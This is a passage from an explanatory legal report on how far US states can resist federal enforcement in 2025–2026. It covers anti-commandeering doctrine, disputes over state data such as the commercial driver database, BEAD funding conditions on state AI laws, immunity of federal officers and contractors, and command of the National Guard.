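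Another dispute concerns a 1996 statute that forbids states and cities to stop their officials from sharing a person's immigration status with federal authorities. Since *Murphy*, several district judges have held that the statute is an unconstitutional order to state governments. The federal appeals court in New York doubted that conclusion in 2020, partly because of the question that *Printz* left open.

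Voter records are a special case because Article I lets Congress override state rules for congressional elections, and the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to make states use a federal voter registration form. A state that refused to hand over its voter list would therefore have to rely mainly on the limits in federal election and privacy statutes.

### What federal enforcement needs from the states

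A computer needs a common identifier to match a person's records across several databases. A Social Security number is ideal, since names are often misspelled or shared by several people. Officers who want to find the person also need a recent address, and perhaps a photograph for face recognition or a record of where the person's car has been.

The federal government already has Social Security numbers, tax returns, and passport and visa photographs. States have driver's license photographs and addresses for most adults. They also have voter lists and the records of people who receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) or food assistance. Local police and private companies run many of the cameras that read license plates.

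Officers then have to act on the results. The United States has more than 700,000 state and local police officers, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation, said in January 2026 that it had 22,000 officers and agents. AI could make this shortage of federal officers worse. If software wrongly linked one record in a thousand, a search of 17 million records would produce 17,000 mistakes, which officers would have to check or else act on unchecked.

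A governor can order state troopers not to make stops based on a federal system's matches, and can keep state analysts from running searches for it. *Printz* protects both decisions even if the federal program is lawful. In July 2025, Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed a Justice Department suit against Illinois and Chicago over policies that limited their help with immigration enforcement, holding that the Tenth Amendment protected their choice not to cooperate. But a state can't physically obstruct federal officers or forbid them to use their own AI systems within its borders.

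### The fights over records in 2025 and 2026

Federal officials have sought several kinds of state records since Trump returned to office, and Democratic-led states have resisted in court. CoastTV's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from obtaining sensitive commercial driver database* reports that Delaware has brought or joined challenges over Medicaid, food-assistance, Treasury and student data.

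| Records | What federal officials did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Passed enrollees' data to immigration authorities | In December 2025 a judge allowed sharing of basic details such as addresses, but not other health data from the states that sued |
| Food assistance | Demanded recipients' data and threatened to cut funds | In October 2025 a judge blocked the demand for the states that sued |
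| Voter lists | Sued states that would not hand over complete lists | Judges dismissed the suits against California and Oregon in early 2026 |
| New York driver records | Sued over a state law restricting immigration officials' access | A judge dismissed the suit in December 2025 |
| Commercial drivers | Demanded a copy of a national index and threatened its operator's funds | A judge issued a preliminary injunction in September 2026 |

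The dispute over commercial drivers shows most clearly how a system for checking one person at a time can come to be used to search everyone in it. Congress created the Commercial Driver's License Information System in 1986 so that a state could check whether an applicant already had a license elsewhere. Its central index contains each driver's name, date of birth, Social Security number and license number, and identifies the state that has the full record. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), a private nonprofit, runs it for the states.

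On 25 June 2026 the federal truck safety agency asked AAMVA for the details of about 17 million drivers, and AAMVA raised privacy concerns. According to Biometric Update's *Judge blocks Trump administration bid for driver identity database*, the agency then told AAMVA to comply by 17 August or risk losing its grants and contract, including about $10 million for running the system. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also subpoenaed the records. AAMVA considered letting individual states opt out but eventually told the states it would comply, and they sued on 13 August.

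Judge Anthony Trenga issued a temporary restraining order eight days later. Federal lawyers could not tell him what the truck safety agency would do with a complete copy that it could not already do by looking up drivers one at a time. They acknowledged that DHS would get the data, and Trenga found a "compelling inference" that immigration enforcement was a large part of the reason for the demand. He thought the states were likely to win under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, the Privacy Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which South Carolina had fought at the Supreme Court a quarter of a century earlier, was now helping other states keep driver records from the federal government.

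The court issued the preliminary injunction on 17 September. It blocks the demand and prevents the government from cutting off AAMVA's money in retaliation, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Secures Preliminary Injunction Blocking Trump Administration's Unlawful Demand* (2026). The injunction doesn't settle whether the government could get the data later with a better explanation or a different procedure. The truck safety agency could still look up individual drivers under the August order.

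The federal government had a real safety concern. In November 2025 California agreed to cancel about 17,000 commercial licenses, many of which would have stayed valid after the driver's permission to be in the country expired. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that every administration since 1988 had had access to the database, and that the states were making it harder to remove dangerous drivers from the road (The Trucker, *Virginia AG responds to initial win in CDL information lawsuit*). A federal copy might well reveal patterns that state-by-state audits miss. That would have been a specific reason for wanting one, but Trenga's account suggests that the department's lawyers didn't give it.

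The food-assistance dispute is similar. The federal government pays for the benefits, so it has a good reason to check whether somebody is collecting them in two states. It would have a stronger case for a system that could be used only for that purpose.

Most of these rulings were based on federal privacy and administrative law, which Congress can amend, so they are less secure than a victory under *Printz* would be. A president with a cooperative Congress could ask for a statute that expressly authorizes a national driver database. The states would then have to persuade the courts to answer the question about information that *Printz* left open.

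### Ways around a refusal

AAMVA's position also shows that a state's refusal may achieve little if someone else has the data. A private contractor has no anti-commandeering right and may depend on federal money. License-plate cameras raise the same problem. In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, said an audit had found border officials using Illinois plate data through the camera company Flock Safety, despite a state law restricting such use. Flock then paused the pilot programs it had been running with federal agencies.

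Federal agencies can also buy data. ICE has paid companies such as LexisNexis for access to databases that combine addresses, phone numbers and other records. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act limits the resale of driver records but has many exceptions. A state can reduce the supply of data by not selling its records, but it can't stop a broker from getting a driver's address from a credit application.

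The president can also get officers and data from states that cooperate. Most Republican-led states gave the Agriculture Department the food-assistance data that Democratic-led states withheld. By late 2025 ICE had more than 1,000 agreements with state and local police agencies whose officers help with immigration enforcement. The right to refuse belongs to the state, not its cities, so a legislature that supports the president can require reluctant local police to cooperate, as the Texas and Florida legislatures have done.

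States cannot withhold records that Washington already has. The Medicaid dispute was about data that states had already reported to the federal health agency to run the program. States had no part in supplying the tax records that the Internal Revenue Service used when it gave addresses for about 47,000 people to ICE in August 2025. A federal judge stopped further sharing under that policy in November, after taxpayer and labor groups sued.

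Refusal therefore leaves gaps in a federal system and raises its cost, but is unlikely to stop it from working. The gaps could be large, because California and New York alone have nearly 60 million residents, and a broker's old address is a poor substitute for a recent license photograph. A state can widen the gaps by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. New Hampshire requires police to purge most license-plate scans within three minutes, which leaves very little for anyone to demand.

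### When Washington may attach conditions to money

O'Connor's opinion in *New York* said that Congress could still encourage states to regulate by attaching conditions to federal funds. She had dissented five years earlier in the leading case on such conditions. Congress had told the transportation secretary to withhold 5 percent of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer.

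In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the condition 7–2. It said that federal spending must serve the general welfare and that Congress must state its conditions clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. The conditions must also relate to the purpose of the money, and they can't require a state to violate someone's constitutional rights. Even a condition that meets these requirements can be invalid if the financial pressure amounts to compulsion. The Court thought losing 5 percent of the highway money was only mild encouragement.

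O'Connor thought the condition had too little to do with building highways. It stopped 19-year-olds from drinking even if they were not going to drive, and did nothing about older drunk drivers, who caused most of the problem. Justice William Brennan thought the Constitution left the drinking age to the states.

The Court first found a federal spending condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid to more people with low incomes, and a state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for people it already covered. Seven justices found that threat unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head" and calculated that a typical state could lose more than 10 percent of its budget. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent. Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor,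 replied that Medicaid was a single program that Congress could change, and that states had no right to keep receiving money on the old terms.

These cases concern what Congress may do. A president who wants to add a condition must also show that Congress authorized an agency to impose it.

### Immigration conditions on other grants

Courts have tested that requirement mostly in disputes over immigration. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department told cities and states they would lose certain police grants unless they cooperated with immigration officers. Several federal appeals courts ruled that Congress had not authorized the conditions, but the one in New York upheld them. The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement because the Biden administration dropped the policy.

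The second Trump administration has attached similar conditions to many more programs. In September 2025 Judge William Smith struck down such conditions on disaster and security grants. DHS then sent some states grant documents saying that the conditions would take effect again if a higher court lifted his order. Smith called this a "ham-handed attempt to bully the states" and ordered DHS to remove the conditions. In November Judge John McConnell ruled that the Transportation Department could not require states to help with immigration enforcement in return for road and transit money.

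Delaware's attorney general says that challenges to immigration conditions have preserved more than $300 million for that small state, according to CoastTV. But Congress has expressly allowed the Transportation Department to withhold some highway money from a state that breaks federal rules on commercial licenses. The department used that power in January 2026, when it said it would withhold about $160 million from California for being slow to cancel the 17,000 licenses. A state has a much weaker case against a penalty that Congress itself wrote and linked to the program.

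### The broadband money in Executive Order 14365

Trump's December 2025 order applies the same method to state AI laws, using money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created this $42.45 billion program in 2021, mainly to bring fast internet service to places without it. The Trump administration told states to choose cheaper projects, which left about $21 billion unspent. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, says in *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* that Congress also allowed other uses for the money, including internet access programs and workforce training.

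The order gave NTIA 90 days to announce who could receive the remaining money. States that Commerce listed as having "onerous" AI laws were to lose their funds for uses other than construction, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." The order also directed other agencies to consider attaching AI conditions to their discretionary grants.

NTIA missed the deadline of 11 March 2026. That month, its chief of staff said the restriction would affect only "a handful of states" whose laws directly concerned AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). Leading House Democrats called the plan "blatantly unlawful." Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised the rules for June, then NTIA head Arielle Roth promised them for the summer. On 3 September the agency announced that some of the money would pay for another round of construction and left other uses to "subsequent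 guidance" (Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026)). States were still waiting on 30 September, when six senators from both parties asked for the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

If NTIA imposes the AI condition, the states' best argument will be that Congress did not authorize it. The law that created BEAD contains nothing about AI regulation. It lets the head of NTIA approve additional uses for the money, and the government might argue that this discretion includes deciding which states deserve it. But choosing between uses such as computer training and Wi-Fi for apartment buildings is very different from judging a state's laws on another subject. In 2025 the Senate also rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that would have been a condition of receiving broadband money.

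The states also have a strong argument about notice. Congress offered the money in 2021, years before SB 53 existed, and 52 states and territories had signed their grant agreements by the end of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. It would be hard to claim that they knowingly accepted a condition NTIA had not yet written.

The argument that AI laws are unrelated to broadband is good but less certain. Trump's order told NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens BEAD's goals, for instance by slowing the growth of AI services that need fast connections. The connection is weak, since an AI lab's safety report does not keep a rural home from getting internet service. But in *Dole*, the Court accepted a fairly loose connection between the drinking age and highway funding, and only O'Connor objected to that connection.

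The states would probably lose a coercion claim. NTIA originally allotted California about $1.86 billion, and the state is taking $1.42 billion for construction, which suggests that roughly $440 million is at stake. That would be a one-time loss of less than 0.15 percent of a state budget of more than $300 billion, which is closer to South Dakota's highway money than to Medicaid. Illinois may have even less to lose, because it planned to spend most of its allotment on construction.

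The small sums also limit what the president can achieve. California is unlikely to give up SB 53 for $440 million, though a poorer state considering its first AI law might find the money harder to refuse. The order may also have deterred so few states partly because NTIA didn't say which laws counted. The delay has kept money from every state, including those with no AI laws, which gives some Republican senators reason to complain too. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, for example, wants to spend some of the money on farm technology.

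### A broadband condition already in force

NTIA has gone further in Condition 50 of its grant terms, which stops a state from enforcing net neutrality rules (requirements that internet providers treat all traffic equally) or certain price rules against companies that receive BEAD money. According to *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026), the condition can apply even where those companies provide service without federal help.

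In May 2026 NTIA told internet companies to report any state that left the required language out of its contracts, and warned that the omission could put the state's grant at risk. New York's broadband office replied only that providers must follow all applicable laws, including the state's cap on prices for low-income households (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026)).

Condition 50 is easier to defend than the AI condition because it concerns broadband, and states could read it before they signed. It also applies to the construction money their residents are waiting for. Consumer groups urged Governor Newsom to reject the grant or challenge the condition in court. In November California accepted the $1.4 billion while saying it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan,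 2026). If NTIA withholds payments over that position, the state will have to stop enforcing the law against those companies or fight for money it has already promised them.

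## Federal immunity from state law

A state can refuse to help a federal program, but it has far less power to tell federal officials how to run one. The limits depend on whom the state is trying to regulate. State law cannot regulate a federal agency unless Congress allows it. A state can prosecute a federal officer, but only if the officer lacked federal authority for the act or did more than the job reasonably required. A company that works for the government has to obey most state laws, like any other business. A single AI search can involve the agency that orders it, the officer who acts on the result, and the company that supplies the software.

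### What a state may not do to a federal agency

In 1818 Maryland taxed banks that the state had not chartered, and the Baltimore branch of the national bank refused to pay. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to create the bank and struck down the tax. Chief Justice Marshall reasoned that voters normally protect themselves from heavy taxes by removing the legislators who impose them. But Maryland's legislators were taxing an institution that served the whole country, and only Marylanders could vote them out. His argument is an early version of the minority-rule objection to state power, and it is still the best reason for giving the federal government immunity. Marshall did allow Maryland to tax the bank's land as it taxed other land in the state.

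Courts have since developed two rules, together called intergovernmental immunity. One bars states from regulating the federal government directly, even through a law that applies to everyone. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a postal employee who had driven a mail truck without a state license. Maryland required every driver to have a license, but the Post Office had decided that the employee was fit to carry the mail, and the state could not add its own condition.

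The other rule forbids states from discriminating against the federal government or the companies it deals with. In 2018 Washington State made it easier for sick workers to claim compensation if they had worked, directly or indirectly, for the United States at Hanford, a site that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The law presumed that this work had caused many of their illnesses, but it did not apply the same presumption to private employers elsewhere in the state. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law discriminated against the federal government and its contractors, because it put the cost of meeting a real need on the federal government alone.

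Congress can waive this immunity if it does so clearly. Environmental statutes, for example, make federal facilities follow many state pollution rules. Congress could also let states inspect the AI systems that federal agencies use for enforcement, although a president who objected could veto the bill.

### California's mask and identification laws

In September 2025, after masked immigration agents made arrests across the state, California passed two laws on police conduct that covered federal officers. The No Secret Police Act restricted face coverings. The No Vigilantes Act required officers out of uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number during planned arrests and crowd control, with exceptions for undercover work and emergencies. A willful violation was a misdemeanor. The Justice Department sued that November.

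Bonta argued that Californians could not tell a masked officer from a criminal. The department replied that identification exposed agents and their families to harassment and violence, according to *Federal judge bars California from enforcing mask ban against federal agents* (Phillips, 2026). Either concern could justify a policy, but the courts had to decide whether California could set that policy for federal agents.

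On 9 February 2026, Judge Christina Snyder blocked California's mask ban but let its identification rule stand. She found the mask ban discriminatory because it exempted the state police. The identification rule applied to all officers, and the federal government had not shown that anonymity was essential to its operations. The Los Angeles Times' *California's 'No Vigilantes Act' requiring ID from immigration agents blocked* (2026) reports that she thought the rule was more like a highway speed limit than a direct regulation of the government.

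A three-judge appeals panel suspended the identification rule in April. Judge Mark Bennett (2026), in *United States of America v. State of California*, wrote that Snyder had "asked the wrong question." He reasoned that the degree of interference matters when a state regulates a federal contractor, but that any interference is too much when it regulates the government itself. Bennett accepted that some general rules might apply to federal officers, such as a traffic rule about turning at street corners, because those rules govern things any citizen might do, whereas the No Vigilantes Act applied only to law enforcement.

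The panel confirmed this view on 14 October and ordered a preliminary injunction. According to Moore's *9th Circuit Hands Trump Administration Decisive Win Over California's 'No Vigilantes Act'* (2026), it also refused to leave the question to individual prosecutions. Otherwise, officers would have had to risk arrest before they could raise a defense. On 17 November Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing either law against federal agents. California agreed to accept the judgment without further appeal but still disputed the government's claims, according to California Political Review's *Federal Judge Blocks California's Entire 'No Secret Police Act'* (2026).

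The Supreme Court therefore never considered the case. The October decision binds federal courts in the nine western states of the Ninth Circuit, but judges elsewhere could rule differently on similar laws. California's laws can still restrain state and local officers. After the April ruling, Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Special Bulletin re United States of America v. State of California* advised that local police still had to follow both laws.

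Governor Newsom signed a new mask ban in September 2026 that also covers state police, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills pushing back on Trump's immigration agenda* (2026). At a hearing on the first ban, federal lawyers had conceded that including all officers would remove the discrimination, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes. But a law that directly regulates the federal government is invalid even if it treats all officers equally, so the new ban looks almost as weak as the old one.

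Newsom also banned electric shock gloves, which DHS reportedly planned to buy for its agents. Bill Essayli, a senior federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said he had advised DHS to disregard that law (The Blaze, *Ninth Circuit SLAPS DOWN Newsom law restricting ICE operations* (2026)). Bennett's April opinion gave his advice good support. His advice also shows how little such a law can do by itself, since California would have had to charge an agent or go to court to enforce it.

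### When a state can prosecute a federal officer

In August 1889 David Terry, a former chief justice of California, struck US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field in a railway restaurant. Terry had threatened Field over a case involving Terry's wife. David Neagle, a deputy US marshal guarding Field, shot Terry dead, and California charged Neagle with murder. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court ordered the state to release him.

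Under the Court's reasoning, a federal officer is immune from state prosecution if federal law authorized the officer's act and the officer did no more than was "necessary and proper" to carry it out. This protection is called Supremacy Clause immunity. When both conditions are met, a state conviction would punish the officer for doing what federal law required, and the Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail. The prosecution can continue if either condition is not met, because no federal duty then conflicts with the state's criminal law.

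No statute had directed marshals to guard judges, so the Court based Neagle's authority on the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out. A president can therefore sometimes satisfy the first part of the test by giving an order, but he cannot authorize what the Constitution or a valid statute forbids. If a judge had barred an agency from searching a state database and an agent broke into it anyway, an order from Washington would be a poor defense against a state computer crime charge.

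On the second part, courts usually ask whether the officer honestly thought the act was necessary and whether that belief was reasonable. This test can protect an officer who made a serious mistake. In *Clifton v. Cox* (1977), an appeals court ended California's prosecution of a federal agent who had shot a man running from a cabin during a drug raid. The agent had mistakenly believed that a colleague had just been shot. An agent who arrested the wrong person because of a face-recognition match could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker if the software had marked the match as doubtful, which is one reason prosecutors would want the system's logs.

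Federal officers do not always win immunity before trial. In 1992 an FBI sniper, Lon Horiuchi, killed Vicki Weaver as she stood behind a cabin door at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. A county prosecutor charged him with involuntary manslaughter. In 2001 an appeals court voted six to five to let the case continue, because the facts that would decide his immunity were disputed. A newly elected prosecutor then dropped the charge, and the court withdrew its decision. Even a plausible state case can fail if prosecutors are unwilling to pursue it for years.

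A federal officer can also move a state prosecution to federal court if it concerns official acts and the officer has a plausible federal defense. Congress allows this so that local hostility does not decide the case. Two postal drivers in California failed to move their traffic cases, one involving a cyclist's death, because they offered no federal defense (*Mesa v. California*, 1989). Moving the case changes the judge and the pool of jurors, but state prosecutors still try it under state criminal law. The president cannot pardon a resulting conviction, because the pardon power covers only federal offenses.

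Since 2025, a more immediate problem for states has been getting evidence. Immigration agents killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January 2026. After Good's death, the FBI shut Minnesota's investigators out of an inquiry they had expected to be joint. After Pretti's, federal officers turned away state investigators who had a warrant for the scene, and a federal judge temporarily barred the destruction of evidence. Immunity from conviction does not entitle federal officials to conceal evidence, but while they hold the evidence, a state prosecutor may be unable to show that an agent acted unreasonably.

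The Justice Department has also threatened state officials directly. In October 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, warned California's leaders that the department would prosecute people who obstructed federal agents by arresting them. A federal officer who is plainly doing his job needs some such protection, or local police could stop a lawful federal operation by arresting everyone in it. But a local officer may face the same threat for arresting a federal agent who has committed a real crime.

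California has since extended its program for investigating police killings of unarmed people to killings by immigration agents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signs new laws to rein in immigration agents* (2026) predicts that the 1890 ruling will be an immediate obstacle. The ruling is a greater obstacle to prosecution than to investigation, since the state cannot know whether an agent acted reasonably until somebody investigates. A public account could also be useful to Congress, journalists and the victim's family even if nobody is charged.

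### Suits against federal officers for damages

An 1871 federal statute lets people sue state and local officers who violate their rights. No equivalent statute covers federal officers. The Supreme Court allowed a suit against federal officers over an illegal search in *Bivens* (1971), but since 1980 it has refused to extend that ruling to new situations. In 2022 it rejected a claim against a Border Patrol agent.

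California's No Kings Act (SB 747) tries to fill this gap by letting people sue federal officers personally for violating the US Constitution. It took effect on 29 September 2026, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *California Authorizes People To Sue ICE, Border Patrol For Constitutional Violations*. Allen writes in *Protect Democracy applauds Governor Newsom's signing of the No Kings Act* (2026) that California was the fifth state that year to pass such a law and that the laws cover more than 70 million Americans. In December 2025, the Justice Department sued Illinois over a similar law.

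The states have a better argument here than they had over masks. SB 747 adds no new rule for federal agents, who must obey the Constitution anyway. In 1988 Congress made a suit against the United States the only remedy for most wrongs by federal employees on duty, but it exempted claims "brought for a violation of the Constitution." The federal government can answer that Congress meant to preserve *Bivens* suits, not to let states create their own versions. It can also argue that officers who might lose their savings will hesitate to do dangerous work. Dozens of California police agencies opposed the bill on similar grounds, saying it would encourage second-guessing of good-faith decisions.

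A Los Angeles lawyer quickly added claims under SB 747 to suits by three US citizens over violent arrests in 2025. She sued DHS and several agents, whom she listed as "John Does" because she did not have their names, according to KTVU's *3 Californians amend immigration lawsuits after 'No Kings Act' signed into law*. The mask litigation affects these cases too, because a right to sue an officer is much less useful when the officer is anonymous. A court may still order the government to identify the officer later.

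A person arrested because of a bad AI match could sue under SB 747, arguing that the agents lacked probable cause. The agents would probably claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was illegal. If courts allow that defense under the state law, it will be especially strong when the technology is new, because few earlier cases will have dealt with it.

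The injured person could also sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government pay for some wrongs by its employees. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), a family sued after FBI agents raided the wrong house in Atlanta, a mistake their leader blamed on his GPS device. The Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gave the government no defense, because Congress had made state injury law the standard for such suits. It left a lower court to decide whether one of the act's exceptions applied. Errors in an AI system could lead to similar suits, in which taxpayers rather than the agent would pay any damages.

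### Why contractors have less protection

A state can usually tax and regulate a private company that sells to the federal government, even if the government pays higher prices as a result. The company chooses to make the sale and keeps the profit, and signing a contract does not make it part of the government.

The Supreme Court gave states considerable room in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990). North Dakota made out-of-state suppliers report the liquor they sold to military bases and label each bottle, to keep cheap liquor from reaching the ordinary market. Some suppliers raised their prices or stopped shipping. The Court upheld both rules, the labeling rule by five votes to four. The justices in the majority thought the state was regulating the suppliers, not the armed forces, and that its liquor regulations as a whole did not treat the military worse than other buyers.

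Two later cases set a limit. A California law would have phased out privately run detention centers, the only kind ICE used in the state, forcing the agency to move detainees elsewhere or build its own centers. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), an appeals court ruled 8–3 for the company that ran several of the centers. Bennett's opinion quotes the majority's statement that contractors "do not stand on the same footing as the federal government." California still lost because its law would have prevented the federal government from detaining people in the way it had chosen.

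*CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025) applied similar reasoning to a state law against new or renewed contracts for immigration detention. The Third Circuit struck down the law as applied to a private detention center by two votes to one, finding that it interfered too much with a core federal function. New Jersey's law failed even though it was narrower than California's, which also covered private prisons. In both cases, the state formally regulated a company but prevented the federal government from doing something that only a government does.

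Ordinary state rules on how the same centers operate have fared better in court. GEO paid detainees in Washington State a dollar a day for work such as cooking and cleaning. In January 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that GEO owed them the state's minimum wage, because the rule governed the company's pay and did not limit whom the government could detain.

The Supreme Court's *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026) concerned a different protection, which comes from a 1940 case and shields contractors from liability for doing what the government lawfully told them to do. Detainees in Colorado accused GEO of making them clean shared areas under threat of solitary confinement. GEO claimed the protection, but a trial judge found that the government had not required the cleaning policy. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, as officials with immunity often can. The Court ruled that GEO had to wait until the case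 ended, because the 1940 rule is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued.

Because of that timing, an AI company that was sued would have to produce documents and answer questions before a higher court considered its defense. The public might then learn how a federal AI system worked, even if the company eventually won. But judges can keep classified material out of a case, and a contractor acting under a federal officer's direction can often move the suit to federal court.

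Military suppliers have one stronger defense. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not open an escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that state law could not make the manufacturer liable for the design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer had disclosed the dangers it knew about. An AI company that built a targeting system to a detailed military specification might qualify for this defense, but one that sold the military its ordinary chatbot probably would not.

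### Four AI laws

**A ban on facial recognition, applied to a federal agent.** If a state bans police from using facial recognition and charges an ICE agent who scans a face at a traffic stop, the state will almost certainly lose. The ban controls how a federal officer does federal work, just as the No Vigilantes Act did. Banning everyone from using the technology would help the state a little, since it could compare its law to a traffic rule. But Maryland's licensing law also covered every driver, and it still could not apply to a mail driver. The agent could also rely on *Neagle* if the agency had lawfully authorized the scan and the scan was a reasonable way to do the job.

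If a state applies the same ban to the vendor, the result depends more on how the state writes the law. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces. Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from photographs on the internet, settled a suit under that law in 2022. It agreed to stop offering the database to most private businesses nationwide and, for five years, to Illinois agencies, but it could keep selling to federal agencies.

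If Illinois tried to stop those federal sales too, Clearview could point out that the law exempts contractors for state agencies but not contractors for federal agencies, which looks like the discrimination in *United States v. Washington*. Illinois could remove the exemption, but a law that left ICE with no supplier would raise the problem in *GEO Group v. Newsom*. The state would do better to limit how companies collect residents' photographs, whoever the customer is. This would make a federal system less complete without restricting what the government may buy.

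A general safety-reporting law like SB 53 should survive an immunity challenge even when applied to a company that also sells to the military. It covers developers because they train powerful models, whether or not they have federal customers. That makes it easier to defend than North Dakota's labeling rule, which applied only to bottles going to federal bases. A state would have more trouble demanding a report on a classified model that the company made only for the military, because federal secrecy law could preempt that demand. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

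**A tax on federal AI contracts only** would be discrimination even though the company, not the government, would owe it. California may soon test a similar tax. In September 2026, Newsom signed a 25 percent tax on companies that operate immigration detention centers, which a fiscal analysis expects to raise $177 million. California can argue that it is taxing a type of business, but only the federal government detains people for immigration violations, so the companies that pay will be federal contractors, like the employers in the Hanford case.

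A tax on all AI sales in the state would be far safer. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court let a state tax contractors at federal nuclear laboratories even though the federal government would bear the cost. Under a general tax, the legislature would have to charge local hospitals, shops and software firms the same rate as a company selling to ICE, and would answer to them at the next election. Marshall thought Maryland's bank tax lacked that political check.

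## Who commands the National Guard

Immunity protects federal officers from state law but does not increase their number. Suppose an AI system selected thousands of people for questioning in a city whose police refused to help. The federal government would soon run short of agents, and until machines can patrol streets, the most obvious reserve is the National Guard. It has about 430,000 members, most of them part-time, in units organized by state. In 2025 Trump took command of several states' units over their governors' objections, and the courts had to decide when a president may do that.

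### State service, federal pay and federal service

A Guard member serves in one of three legal statuses. The status determines who commands the member and whether the member may do police work.

| Condition | Who commands | Who pays | Police work |
|---|---|---|---|
| State service | Governor | State | If state law allows it |
| State command with federal pay | Governor | Federal government | If state law allows it |
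| Federal service | President | Federal government | Generally only if Congress has authorized it |

Governors use state service mainly for floods, fires and riots. State command with federal pay exists largely for training, but Congress also allows it for supporting missions that the president or the defense secretary requests. Governors can decline these requests. If a governor agrees, the federal government pays for the troops but doesn't command them, so the main federal limit on military policing doesn't apply.

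Federalization transfers Guard members from the governor's command to the president's. The governor then can't send them to a wildfire or an earthquake. CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom complained Trump had removed California's troops from "essential public safety operations." Washington, D.C., has no governor, so the president commands its Guard at all times.

### When a president may use troops at home

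The Constitution gives Congress the power to call up the militia, so a president who wants to federalize the Guard needs a statute. Trump relied on Section 12406, which covers three situations:

- a foreign nation has invaded the United States or there is a danger that it will;
- there is a rebellion, or a danger of one, against the federal government's authority;
- the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law.

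A separate statute, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorized it. (A *posse comitatus* was the group of residents a sheriff could summon to help catch a criminal.) Soldiers therefore can't ordinarily make arrests or search houses for the police.

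The Insurrection Act is the most important exception. It lets a president use both federalized Guard units and regular soldiers to enforce the law on any of three grounds. The first is that a state asks for help against an insurrection. The second is that the president considers it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts because of obstruction or rebellion. The third is that violence or a conspiracy is obstructing federal law, or depriving people of constitutional rights that the state can't or won't protect. The second and third grounds don't require a governor's consent. Before using troops under the act, the president must order the people involved to disperse. President Dwight Eisenhower relied on the act at Little Rock in 1957.

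### How far courts defer

In 1814, during the war with Britain, President Madison called up the militia, and a New York militiaman named Jacob Mott failed to report for duty. A court-martial fined him $96, and a federal officer seized his property to collect it. Mott argued, among other things, that nobody had shown that the emergency was real. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), Justice Joseph Story wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the authority to decide whether an emergency exists "belongs exclusively to the President." He reasoned that an army could hardly function if every soldier could demand proof of the danger before obeying.

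*Martin* would leave governors little reason to sue if it applied to every call-up, but it concerned a soldier, Mott, who refused an order in wartime. A governor who sues is asking the court whether Congress has let the president take the state's troops at all, and no battle depends on her obeying before the court rules.

The main precedent for closer review came from a governor's misuse of his own Guard. In 1931, as oil prices collapsed, Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared martial law in four oil-producing counties. After well owners won a federal court order against the state's production limits, he had the Guard enforce limits of his own. The trial court found no riot or insurrection that could justify this. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. It allowed an executive a "range of honest judgment" in responding to disorder, but held that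 courts decide whether he has exceeded it.

In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal limit on governors' power to keep their Guard from training abroad. Congress had required governors to consent to such training, but in 1986 it barred them from refusing because they disliked its location or purpose. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota, who objected to sending his state's Guard to train in Central America, challenged the change. Guard members enlist in a federal reserve force as well as in their state's Guard, and when the president lawfully orders them to federal duty, they temporarily stop being state troops. Governors can therefore veto federal service only if Congress gives them that power.

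In *Perpich*, however, the Court noted that a state may maintain a separate defense force at its own expense, and that the federal government cannot call this force into the armed forces. Such a force could help a governor respond to a disaster while the Guard was under presidential command, but few states have a sizable one.

### California loses command of its Guard

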